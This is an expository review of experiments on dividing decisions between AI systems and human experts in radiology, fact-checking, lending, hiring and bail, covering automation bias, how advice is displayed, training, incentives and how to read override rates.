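Agarwal and colleagues used radiologists' actual decisions, made with and without AI, to calculate the best division of cases. The result therefore doesn't depend on the researchers' less certain estimates of how much weight radiologists give the AI.

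They did have to compare the harm of false alarms with that of misses. The radiologists' probabilities and treatment recommendations show how they weigh the two. The median radiologist recommended treatment when the probability exceeded about 33%, or odds of 0.5, which implies that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss.

The researchers didn't know the dollar cost of a miss, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values. For airspace opacity, this produced a frontier showing the smallest loss achievable for each amount of radiologists' time. The frontier runs from the AI deciding every case, which takes no radiologist time, to the hospital minimising mistakes however much time that takes.

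Radiologists working alone spent 2.8 minutes per patient, and their mistakes did as much harm as about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. Assigning each case to the AI, a radiologist or both so as to minimize this harm would also save $4.9 of radiologists' time per case. Most of the saving comes from leaving about half of the cases to the AI alone. The gains would be similar if every radiologist already saw the AI's output.

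If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As misses become very costly, the share of cases that involve a radiologist rises to 51%, and most of those should go to a radiologist without AI. The AI should still decide the rest, even when time hardly matters, because involving a radiologist in those cases wouldn't reduce the loss.

If radiologists reasoned perfectly and a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, where a radiologist would have made the same decision. Radiologists with AI would decide the other 79%. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the mistakes they make now, and better training could weaken it.

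The results were similar for abnormalities of the heart and the space around it, and when the cost of a radiologist's time varied with the AI's output. But all these results depend on the Mount Sinai panel's opinion of which decisions were right. The AI looked weaker when other participants set the standard, so the best division by that standard might give it fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the division from past readings, and no radiologist has worked under it.

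### Several findings per patient

The calculation considers one finding at a time, but a radiologist usually has to check an X-ray for several. Suppose the AI can settle half of all cases for each of two findings, independently. A radiologist can skip the patient only if the AI settles both, which happens 25% of the time. With four findings, this falls to about 6%. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limit and say their approach suits cases where the treating doctor asks about one particular finding.

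A hospital could instead show the AI's output for some findings and ask the doctor to judge the others unaided. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the records of patients in acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. One group of clinicians saw the AI's score for all three diseases. The other group saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

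For diseases where the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. Hiding the prediction recovered part of the lost accuracy. However, clinicians who knew the AI had deferred to them left more diseases untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

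An expert who knows that an AI has abstained may therefore decide differently from one who has no AI. A hospital that used its radiologists' unaided readings to predict how they would handle deferred cases could underestimate how much disease they would miss. The problem could be worse with a real system, because Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to hide by using the known diagnoses, which a real system would not have.

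### Predicting accuracy from one curve

Testing every way of dividing cases and displaying the AI's output would take too many experiments. In a fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky instead measure one curve and use it to predict how well untested policies would work. The curve, V(x), is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of *x*. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, it contains everything a designer needs to know about people's behavior.

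The AI alone is right with a probability equal to the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. For example, if it gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, calling the statement false will be right 80% of the time. To maximise accuracy, the designer should automate a case when the AI's probability of being right is above V(x) and otherwise give it to a person.

Suppose the AI rates one statement as 95% likely to be true and another as 55%. People who see "95%" are right 88% of the time, because they sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't. People who see "55%" are right 65% of the time, because they can look for other evidence. So the AI should decide the first statement, and a person should decide the second. If the two kinds of statement are equally common, dividing them this way gives the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 76.5% for people who see the AI's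 probability for every statement.

For a Bayesian expert, V(x) is never below the AI's own accuracy, because the expert could always copy the AI. Automating their cases would therefore never improve accuracy, although it could save time.

The shape of the curve also shows whether to give people the exact probability. Suppose half of the delegated statements have a probability of 40% and half have 60%. People are right 63% of the time when they see "40%" and 65% when they see "60%", or 64% on average. If the designer shows "50%" for both, and V(50%) is 62%, accuracy falls by two percentage points. When the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like this, showing the exact probability is best. The fact-checking curve was approximately convex. The curve can bend the other way if people stop making an effort when the AI seems confident, and then a vaguer message can be better.

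### The assumption behind the curve

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the policy that produced it. V(50%), their accuracy when shown a probability of 50%, must therefore be the same whether the AI rated the case at 50% or the designer mixed cases the AI rated at 0% and 100%.

This assumption fails if the person and the AI have exactly the same evidence. When the AI is really undecided, so is the person, who will be right half the time. But when the AI is certain and the designer shows "50%" instead of its answer, the person is also certain and will always be right. Amin and colleagues point out that the assumption usually fails when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, as it does when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray. The fact-checkers' unaided assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so fact-checking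 was a relatively favourable test.

People might also react differently to "likely true" and "81%", even when both convey the same information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky avoided this problem in their experiment by always showing a number.

The AI's probabilities also have to stay calibrated. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a model can be confidently wrong, and its stated uncertainty then won't reveal the error. If the AI in the example were right on only 80% of the statements it rated at 95%, automating them would be a mistake wherever people could do better than 80%. The hospital might not notice, because nobody would be reading those cases.

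### Five policies for fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the curve in the first stage of their experiment and tested five policies in the second. They added the plan for the second stage to the experiment's public registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), on 30 August, before that stage began in September. Each of the 2,000 participants judged eight statements under each policy. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, including the automated statements, and the average human time per statement.

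| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides below 33% and above 69%; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides up to 39% and from 68%; people know only that 57% of the rest are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
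| People decide everything and know only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result, but the errors were probably not all due to chance (joint test, p = 0.01). People without AI did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for them. This violates the assumption and means that V(65%) underestimates how well people do on the full mix of statements. The fall from 73.5% to 72.3% has a different explanation, because the policy was the same in both stages. The second group of participants worked faster and may have differed in other ways.

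The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people added something, and it beat showing people the AI's probability on every statement by 2.6 points. But once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44), and the policy took four more seconds of human time per statement.

The small gain makes sense, because automating the cases where the AI is confident leaves people with those where it helps least. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also reports that selective automation had the highest accuracy on one of its tasks. But the researchers calculated that figure from answers given in another condition, so they didn't test how people behave when they get only the difficult cases.

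### Experts who adapt to the system

People can change how they decide once they know which cases the AI keeps. Suppose the AI automatically accepts every statement it rates above 58% and sends the rest to people. If people judged those statements as they did when they saw the full mix, they would be right 61.2% of the time. The figure on the curve is 65.3%, which assumes people know that the remaining statements are less likely to be true. Ignoring this change would understate how useful human judgement is. A workplace should therefore tell its staff how the system selects their cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky didn't test this policy, but they told participants the share of true statements among their cases.

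Experts could also misreport their opinions to influence the final decision if the system combined them with the AI's. Suppose a hospital averages the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities of disease and treats patients whose average is above 60%. If the radiologist believes the probability is 70% and sees that the AI gives 40%, an honest report would produce an average of 55% and no treatment. Reporting 90% would raise the average to 65% and get the patient treated. A formula fitted to honest opinions would then give worse results than expected.

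Neither research team tested how experts would respond to such a system. In fact-checking, at least, there was little reason to build one, because the best formula for combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% from dividing the cases.

### The effect of a better model

GPT-4o, the fact-checking AI, was a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the same curve to estimate the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and letting the new model search the web. They needed only the new model's probabilities for 5,000 statements, with no new human participants.

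| Estimate | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything with AI | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would contribute very little. The gain from the best division over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, calculated from unrounded figures. On most of the statements that still go to people, they are barely better than the AI.

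These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o. They might trust a newer model more, or search less carefully when they know it has already searched the web. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to give rounded probabilities, which makes the division of cases less precise. When the researchers checked twenty of its apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in twelve, so its true accuracy is probably above 86.4%.

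### Keeping a person in charge

Requiring a person to decide every case also loses more accuracy when the model is better. With GPT-4o, letting people decide everything with the AI's help is an estimated 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the best division of cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap is 3.7 points, because the AI is confident more often and people sometimes wrongly overrule it.

There may still be good reasons to have a person decide, even if that makes decisions less accurate. The law may require it, and patients or defendants may want someone who can answer for the decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants often described arrangements in which an AI did much of the work but people kept authority over important decisions. Counting mistakes and time can show how much accuracy people give up to keep this authority, but not how much the authority is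 worth.

If automation isn't allowed, the remaining choice is when to show experts the AI's output. The fact-checkers were 3.5 points more accurate with the AI's exact probability than without AI, and the three-value version worked just as well. The radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's predictions on every case. The predictions did help when the AI was nearly certain that a finding was absent, so a hospital could try showing them only in those cases.

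An AI can also direct experts' attention without making final decisions. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, it scored mammograms from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and only those scored 10 had two readings. Women in the comparison group had standard double reading without AI.

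AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, without more false positives. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that cancers appeared before the next screening in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. A higher rate with AI could have meant that radiologists were missing more cancers. Because the AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the benefit of dividing the readings from the benefit of this help.

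## Changing the display, the training and the incentives

When an expert has to make the final decision, a hospital can change how the AI presents its advice, how the expert learns to use it, and what the expert gains by being right. Any of these changes can raise accuracy by helping experts tell good advice from bad, or just by getting them to agree with the AI more often. Agreeing more often helps only if the AI is more accurate than the experts are.

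### More agreement or better judgement

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues supplemented the AI's recommendation with a short written explanation and its separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical specifications. The AI was right about 75% of the cars.

| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
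| With separate conclusions | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

With both additions, people accepted about ten percentage points more of the right advice and eight points more of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If they had accepted advice at the same rates from an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the additions would have lowered their accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%.

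In this experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about three points on average. They had no detectable effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, although they should help when the advice rests on bad reasoning. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI had reached its answer without adding any evidence about the car. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model actually reached its answer.

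Evidence that experts can check, such as a link to a court decision, is more promising, but only if they check whether it supports the conclusion. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a passage supported the AI's wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer.

Showing a separate conclusion from each source is meant to reveal conflicts that a single recommendation can hide. In this experiment, it had no effect when the sources conflicted. When the sources agreed, people who saw the separate conclusions rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who didn't see them. People who saw both conclusions seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although the same model had produced both. A designer could show the conclusions only when they conflict, and say how often a conflict means that the advice is wrong.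 Such a warning couldn't have helped anyone in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that conflicts didn't predict errors.

### Simpler recommendations

People who give an AI's advice too little weight may make better decisions when the advice is less detailed. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 US loan specialists each decide on fifty past loan applications. For ten applications the specialists had no AI, and for another ten they saw its estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay on time. For the remaining thirty they saw only whether the estimate was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

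The specialists were right 73.8% of the time with the 50% cut-off, 69.8% with the exact probability and 67.8% without AI. They were also about 7% faster with the 50% cut-off than with the exact probability. They did no better with the other two cut-offs than without AI, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces the gain over the exact probability from 4.0 to 2.9 percentage points.

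A coarser message can offset a specialist's habit of underweighting the AI by making a weak recommendation look stronger. Suppose a specialist always averages their own estimate with the AI's. If the specialist puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 35% and the AI puts it at 55%, the average is 45% and the specialist refuses the loan. Now suppose the specialist sees only "above 50%", and 80% of the applicants the AI rates above 50% repay. The specialist averages 35% with 80%, gets 57.5%, and approves the loan.

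This works well when the expert has nothing to add. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and the specialists' own assessments added no useful information, so the specialists could only gain by agreeing with it more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a coarse message helps anyone recognise bad advice.

Fact-checkers could search for evidence that the AI lacked. If the AI gives a statement a 55% chance of being true, a good search result should usually decide the answer, but it should count for less against a 95% chance. Someone who sees only "probably true" can't tell these cases apart. This probably explains why the best policy in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) showed people the AI's exact prediction on the statements left to them, although a three-level signal did about as well when people judged every statement. Radiologists fall between the two groups, because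 they read the same image as the AI but also know the patient's history.

The cut-off also has to reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off is roughly where someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. That was 50% for the loan specialists, who earned the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct refusal. If an unpaid loan cost three times as much as turning away a good customer, the cut-off would be 75%.

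A coarse message helps some people more than others. Compared with having no AI, the 50% cut-off raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. When the specialists could choose their own display, 69 wanted the exact probability, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI. A bank that imposed one display on everyone would probably miss some of the possible gain. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cut-off for each specialist based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points, but this is a prediction from a statistical model.

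### Recommendations that allow for the expert's response

An AI can also take into account which of its recommendations people will follow. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants, who each judged 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted, while the AI had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to judge applicants correctly 76% of the time.

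An ordinary predictive AI recommended hiring whenever at least half of the applicants with a given personality type were good. Participants with this AI were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% without AI, but they did no better than the AI alone.

Another version was designed on the assumption that people would hire the engineers anyway, so it gave the best recommendation for everyone else. It differed from the ordinary AI only on type E. At least half of the type E applicants were good, but most of those outside engineering were bad, so this version recommended rejecting the whole type. Participants who used it were right 81.6% of the time.

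Participants mostly overruled the redesigned AI where they knew better and used it where they were unsure. They went against its advice in 25.6% of decisions, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary AI, so more agreement can't explain this gain. Someone who followed every recommendation would have done no better with the redesigned AI than with the ordinary one, because the redesigned AI recommended rejecting good engineers.

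The game made this unusually easy, because participants had a chart showing exactly how job and personality determined whether an applicant was good. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants with an AI misunderstood something about how theirs worked, and the gains were clear only among those who answered every question about it correctly. A more complicated version of the AI, which gave no advice on two personality types, should in theory have done best but didn't.

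A hospital would have to learn from its records what its experts already do well. McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the AI on decisions doctors made unaided and the outcomes that followed. The AI would recommend treatment for a given kind of patient if those whom doctors leave untreated would, on average, benefit from it. This requires knowing how patients would have fared if the doctor had decided differently, which hospitals seldom know. The AI would also give some advice that its designers expect experts to reject, so a newcomer who followed all of it could make mistakes that an ordinary AI would have prevented.

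AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments by Buçinca and Gajos with an AI that learned by trial and error how to adapt its support to people. When the researchers set it to maximise accuracy, its users made more accurate decisions than people who always received a recommendation with an explanation.

### When to show advice and when to withhold it

A hospital could have experts record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they examine the case properly and don't anchor on the advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the order by showing the AI's output before the loan application in a random 10% of cases. Changing the order made no systematic difference, and neither did asking for an estimate between the two. But the specialists saw the AI first in only about 600 decisions, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

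In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered alone first did no better than those who used the AI from the start. A better reason for a hospital to ask for a first answer is to measure how the advice changes decisions. Answering first may also make a radiologist look more careful to a jury, but it takes extra time, which could cancel any saving from the AI.

Withholding AI advice on some cases could spare people some of the tiring work of comparing it with their own opinion. Wolczynski and colleagues told some of their 455 participants that the AI would advise them only when its input was likely to help. In fact, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. All participants then received advice on the last two decisions.

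On those last two decisions, the 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest accepted 53.3% of the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it earlier, and 38.2% if it hadn't. They also found the advice less of a burden if it had sometimes been withheld, rating it 2.1 rather than 2.6 on a five-point scale. The other participants accepted less of the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it (68.1%) than if it hadn't (73.4%), though this difference could be due to chance.

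All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the self-rated experts lost nothing by accepting more of it. The experiment did not test whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. A real system would withhold advice that was likely to be wrong, which could bring a separate benefit. But withholding advice could also affect how people handle the cases left to them. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians left more diseases untreated after learning that the AI had deferred to them.

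### Several AIs at once

A second or third AI might catch the first one's mistakes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 participants make fifty predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Every AI was right 70% of the time. Each group predicted either people's income, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet the other person again.

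Three AIs raised average accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7% and median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%, but made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table shows what people with three AIs did when their own first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: AIs split | AIs unanimous | Switched to a wrong majority: AIs split | AIs unanimous |
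|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 90% | 40% | 79% |
| Reoffending | 31% | 54% | 25% | 58% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% | 35% | 68% |

Unanimous advice was more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Giving it more weight can be reasonable. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70%. These AIs had learned from the same data, though, so they probably shared some errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Before showing radiologists the output of three AIs, a hospital should find out how often all three are wrong about the same patient.

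More opinions also take longer to read and can confuse people. When five AIs split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

### Training and feedback

The simplest training is to tell people how accurate the AI is, in case they underestimate it. This made little difference in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, and the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight even though they had read about its performance.

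Average accuracy may be the wrong thing to teach, because experts need to know how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. Practice cases with known outcomes could show them this, but an ordinary set contains too few disagreements to do so efficiently. If a radiologist and an AI disagree on one case in five, fifty practice cases will include only about ten disagreements. Even if the AI is right in 70% of disagreements overall, about 15% of radiologists would find it right in five or fewer of their ten. A hospital could choose mostly cases on which its radiologists and the AI disagree, as long as it warned them that disagreements are less common in real work.

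None of the experiments covered so far isolates the effect of such practice, and Berger and colleagues found only tentative evidence that feedback helps. Even after seeing every outcome, the fact-checkers remained overconfident and the misleading labels still had some influence on Vinas's physicians. Dreyfuss and Hoong reviewed research on training people to avoid errors in reasoning. They conclude that most such training doesn't work unless it is very extensive, such as a course in statistics, and that any benefit tends to stay within one field.

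Feedback could instead show experts how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist might learn, for example, that findings they rate as 95% likely are present only 80% of the time. This targets overconfidence, which did far more damage in fact-checking than distrust of the AI did. It is worth trying because Caplin and colleagues found that calibration correlates with the gain from AI, as did Martin, but neither study tested whether teaching calibration increases the gain. Feedback could also backfire if it made experts who are already too cautious defer to an AI weaker than they are.

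In one experiment, radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had an AI's help. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 11 experienced London radiologists predicted from ordinary brain scans whether a tumour would show up brightly after an injection of contrast dye. Each judged 100 patients with and without the AI.

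Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without such a tumour) rose from 69.8% to 74.3%. With the AI, their average confidence, rated out of ten, rose from 7.1 to 7.6 when they were right and fell from 6.4 to 6.1 when they were wrong. Each extra point of confidence went with about five percentage points more accuracy without the AI and ten and a half with it. The second figure is close to the ten points expected if confidence matched accuracy, with answers rated eight out of ten being right 80% of the time.

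These radiologists may not have learned anything about their own ability, because anyone who becomes more confident when a good AI agrees and less confident when it disagrees will be better calibrated while the AI is on the screen. They also still made many avoidable mistakes, since the AI alone scored 82.4%. The sample was small, too. Of the eleven radiologists, eight improved, two got slightly worse and one stayed the same. Ruffle and colleagues call the sample modest and say it was hard to recruit more specialists because each had to read 100 cases twice.

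### Pay and accountability

Paying for accuracy should help experts who know how to use the advice but don't make the effort. In the example of Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter followed an AI that was right 85% of the time because studying the application wasn't worth the effort. If a bonus raises the value of a right decision from 1 to 1.5 and the effort of studying still subtracts 0.2, following the AI is worth 1.275 and studying is worth 1.3, so the recruiter studies.

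However, people can't learn from a bonus how much weight the AI deserves. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, paying for accuracy made no significant difference, as one would expect if the radiologists were already trying but combining the evidence wrongly. Higher stakes also did little to reduce double-counting in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. The loan specialists and the fact-checkers earned money for correct answers under every condition and still misused the advice, but those experiments had no unpaid group, so we can't tell how much the money helped.

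Bonuses can also reward the wrong behaviour. Most findings on a chest X-ray are rare, so a radiologist paid a fixed amount per correct answer could earn a good deal by answering "absent" almost every time. To prevent this, the bonus scheme would have to penalise a missed disease more than a false alarm. The hospital would also need a reliable way to establish the correct answers, and an expert panel for every patient would cost far more than the bonuses.

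Accountability rules can also tilt decisions. If a hospital requires doctors to write a reason every time they override the AI, but not when they accept its advice, disagreeing takes more work. This gives doctors a reason to accept more advice, both good and bad, and they may already fear that a jury will blame them for overruling the AI. Accepting more advice could raise accuracy if the AI is better than the doctors, but they would catch fewer of its mistakes. The hospital could avoid favouring either choice by asking for reasons in a random sample of decisions, whether or not the doctor agreed with the AI.

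Adding a person to an algorithm doesn't always reduce errors. The loan specialists and the brain-tumour radiologists were both less accurate with the AI than the AI was alone. Yet according to AlphaGalileo, Buçinca points out that many rules requiring human oversight, including the European Union's AI Act, are based on the assumption that adding a person will reduce errors. Making someone responsible for a decision doesn't by itself give them a way to recognise when the AI is wrong.

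## Reading the record after deployment

Once an AI is in daily use, a hospital can easily count how often its experts override it. But a low override rate can mean either that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking it. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for a blood clot and the radiologists reject five, an override rate of 5%. If those five were the only false alarms, both the AI and the radiologists did well. If there were twenty false alarms, the rate would still be 5%, but the radiologists would have missed at least fifteen of them.

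A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. An override is justified only if it leads to a better outcome than the AI's recommendation would have, and nobody sees both outcomes because of the selective labels problem. Experts can also override an AI without disputing its prediction. A judge may agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court but be more willing to take that risk than the people who designed the algorithm.

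### Fewer rejected warnings

Between 2019 and 2022, a large US hospital system introduced an AI that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed about 117,000 scans from before and after the change. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

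Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its warnings. But the radiologists and the AI disagreed about equally often in each direction. In every 1,000 scans, both found a clot in 89, neither did in 878, the AI alone found one in 17, and the radiologist alone in 16. Radiologists therefore disagreed with about 16% of the AI's 106 warnings but only 2% of its 894 negative results. Two equally skilled colleagues would show a similar gap whenever clots are rare.

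Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's warnings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. They may have learned from patients' later results that the warnings were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right, and add that the hospital's incentives, including fear of liability for a missed clot, could have pushed radiologists to agree with the AI.

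The fall in the override rate isn't enough to answer the question. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans a year, of which 88 show a real clot and 12 are false alarms.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | All rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second year, if they only deferred more | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Even pure deference would reduce missed clots in this example from 18 to 7. But seven patients without a clot would be diagnosed with one, and might take blood thinners they don't need. The hospital could find out which row is closer to the truth by asking a panel to reread a random sample of flagged scans from both years, without seeing what the AI or the radiologist had concluded.

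Without such a panel, the record offers only hints. Under both explanations, radiologists should have diagnosed more clots in the second year than in the first. The AI flags about 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more of every 100 warnings would add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The diagnosis rate showed no visible rise, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide an increase that small. If the rate really didn't rise, the AI may have raised fewer false alarms, and the radiologists may not have changed at all. The average could also have moved because sites joined at different times and the mix of radiologists changed.

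Some patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's warning, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. Where the radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot, neither found one on the second scan in 54% of cases. These figures don't show who was right the first time, because a clot can form within a month, or dissolve, especially with treatment. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, and each percentage probably describes fewer than sixty patients.

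Among the most sceptical radiologists, those at the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists deferred too much for a while and then regained their independence. Chance could explain part of this, because the typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and saw about seven warnings a year. If every radiologist had the same underlying rejection rate of 12%, about 41% of them would still reject none of their seven warnings, and about 4% would reject three or more. A hospital that singled out the radiologists with the highest and lowest rejection rates after one year would therefore be responding mostly to chance.

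People with the same override rate can also use AI advice differently. Radiologists could move the mouse pointer over an AI warning to see more information. Those who did this for about 8% of warnings and those who did it for about 45% both agreed with the warnings 81% of the time, compared with 91% for a group in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypasses the AI and the second looks for reasons to reject it. That is plausible, but a radiologist who ignores a warning may still study the scan closely.

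### What bail judges' overrides achieve

To judge overrides, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did this for 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal history, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

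For each judge, Angelova and colleagues calculated the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again. They compared this with the rate they would expect if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Keeping the share equal means a judge doesn't look worse just for being lenient.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the record doesn't show whether they would have misbehaved. The court's rota helps to estimate this because it assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, which gives different judges similar groups. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the people below a certain risk score, and 12% of those released misbehave. Another judge releases 90% of a similar group, and 14% misbehave. Extending this trend to 100% suggests that 16% would misbehave if the algorithm released them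 all. If a judge releases the same share of all defendants as the algorithm would, but 18% of those released misbehave, that judge's overrides have done harm.

On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it in randomly chosen cases.

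Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used contextual information. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) shows that after the less accurate judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. The more accurate judges showed no such drop.

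A court couldn't simply let the best 10% of judges override the algorithm and make the rest follow it, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The estimates also depend on extending the line correctly, though Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of drawing it. In Dane County, by contrast, the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge. Both results can be right, because the Dane County trial involved only one judge and counted unnecessary bail demands as mistakes.

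Judges can also start agreeing with an algorithm more often for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that judges have less to fear from a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it.

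### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Companies rarely assign applicants to managers at random, but they can compare managers who choose from similar applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) made this comparison in *Discretion in Hiring* at 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test more often than others made worse hires, which suggests that they were not generally overruling it because they knew something it missed.

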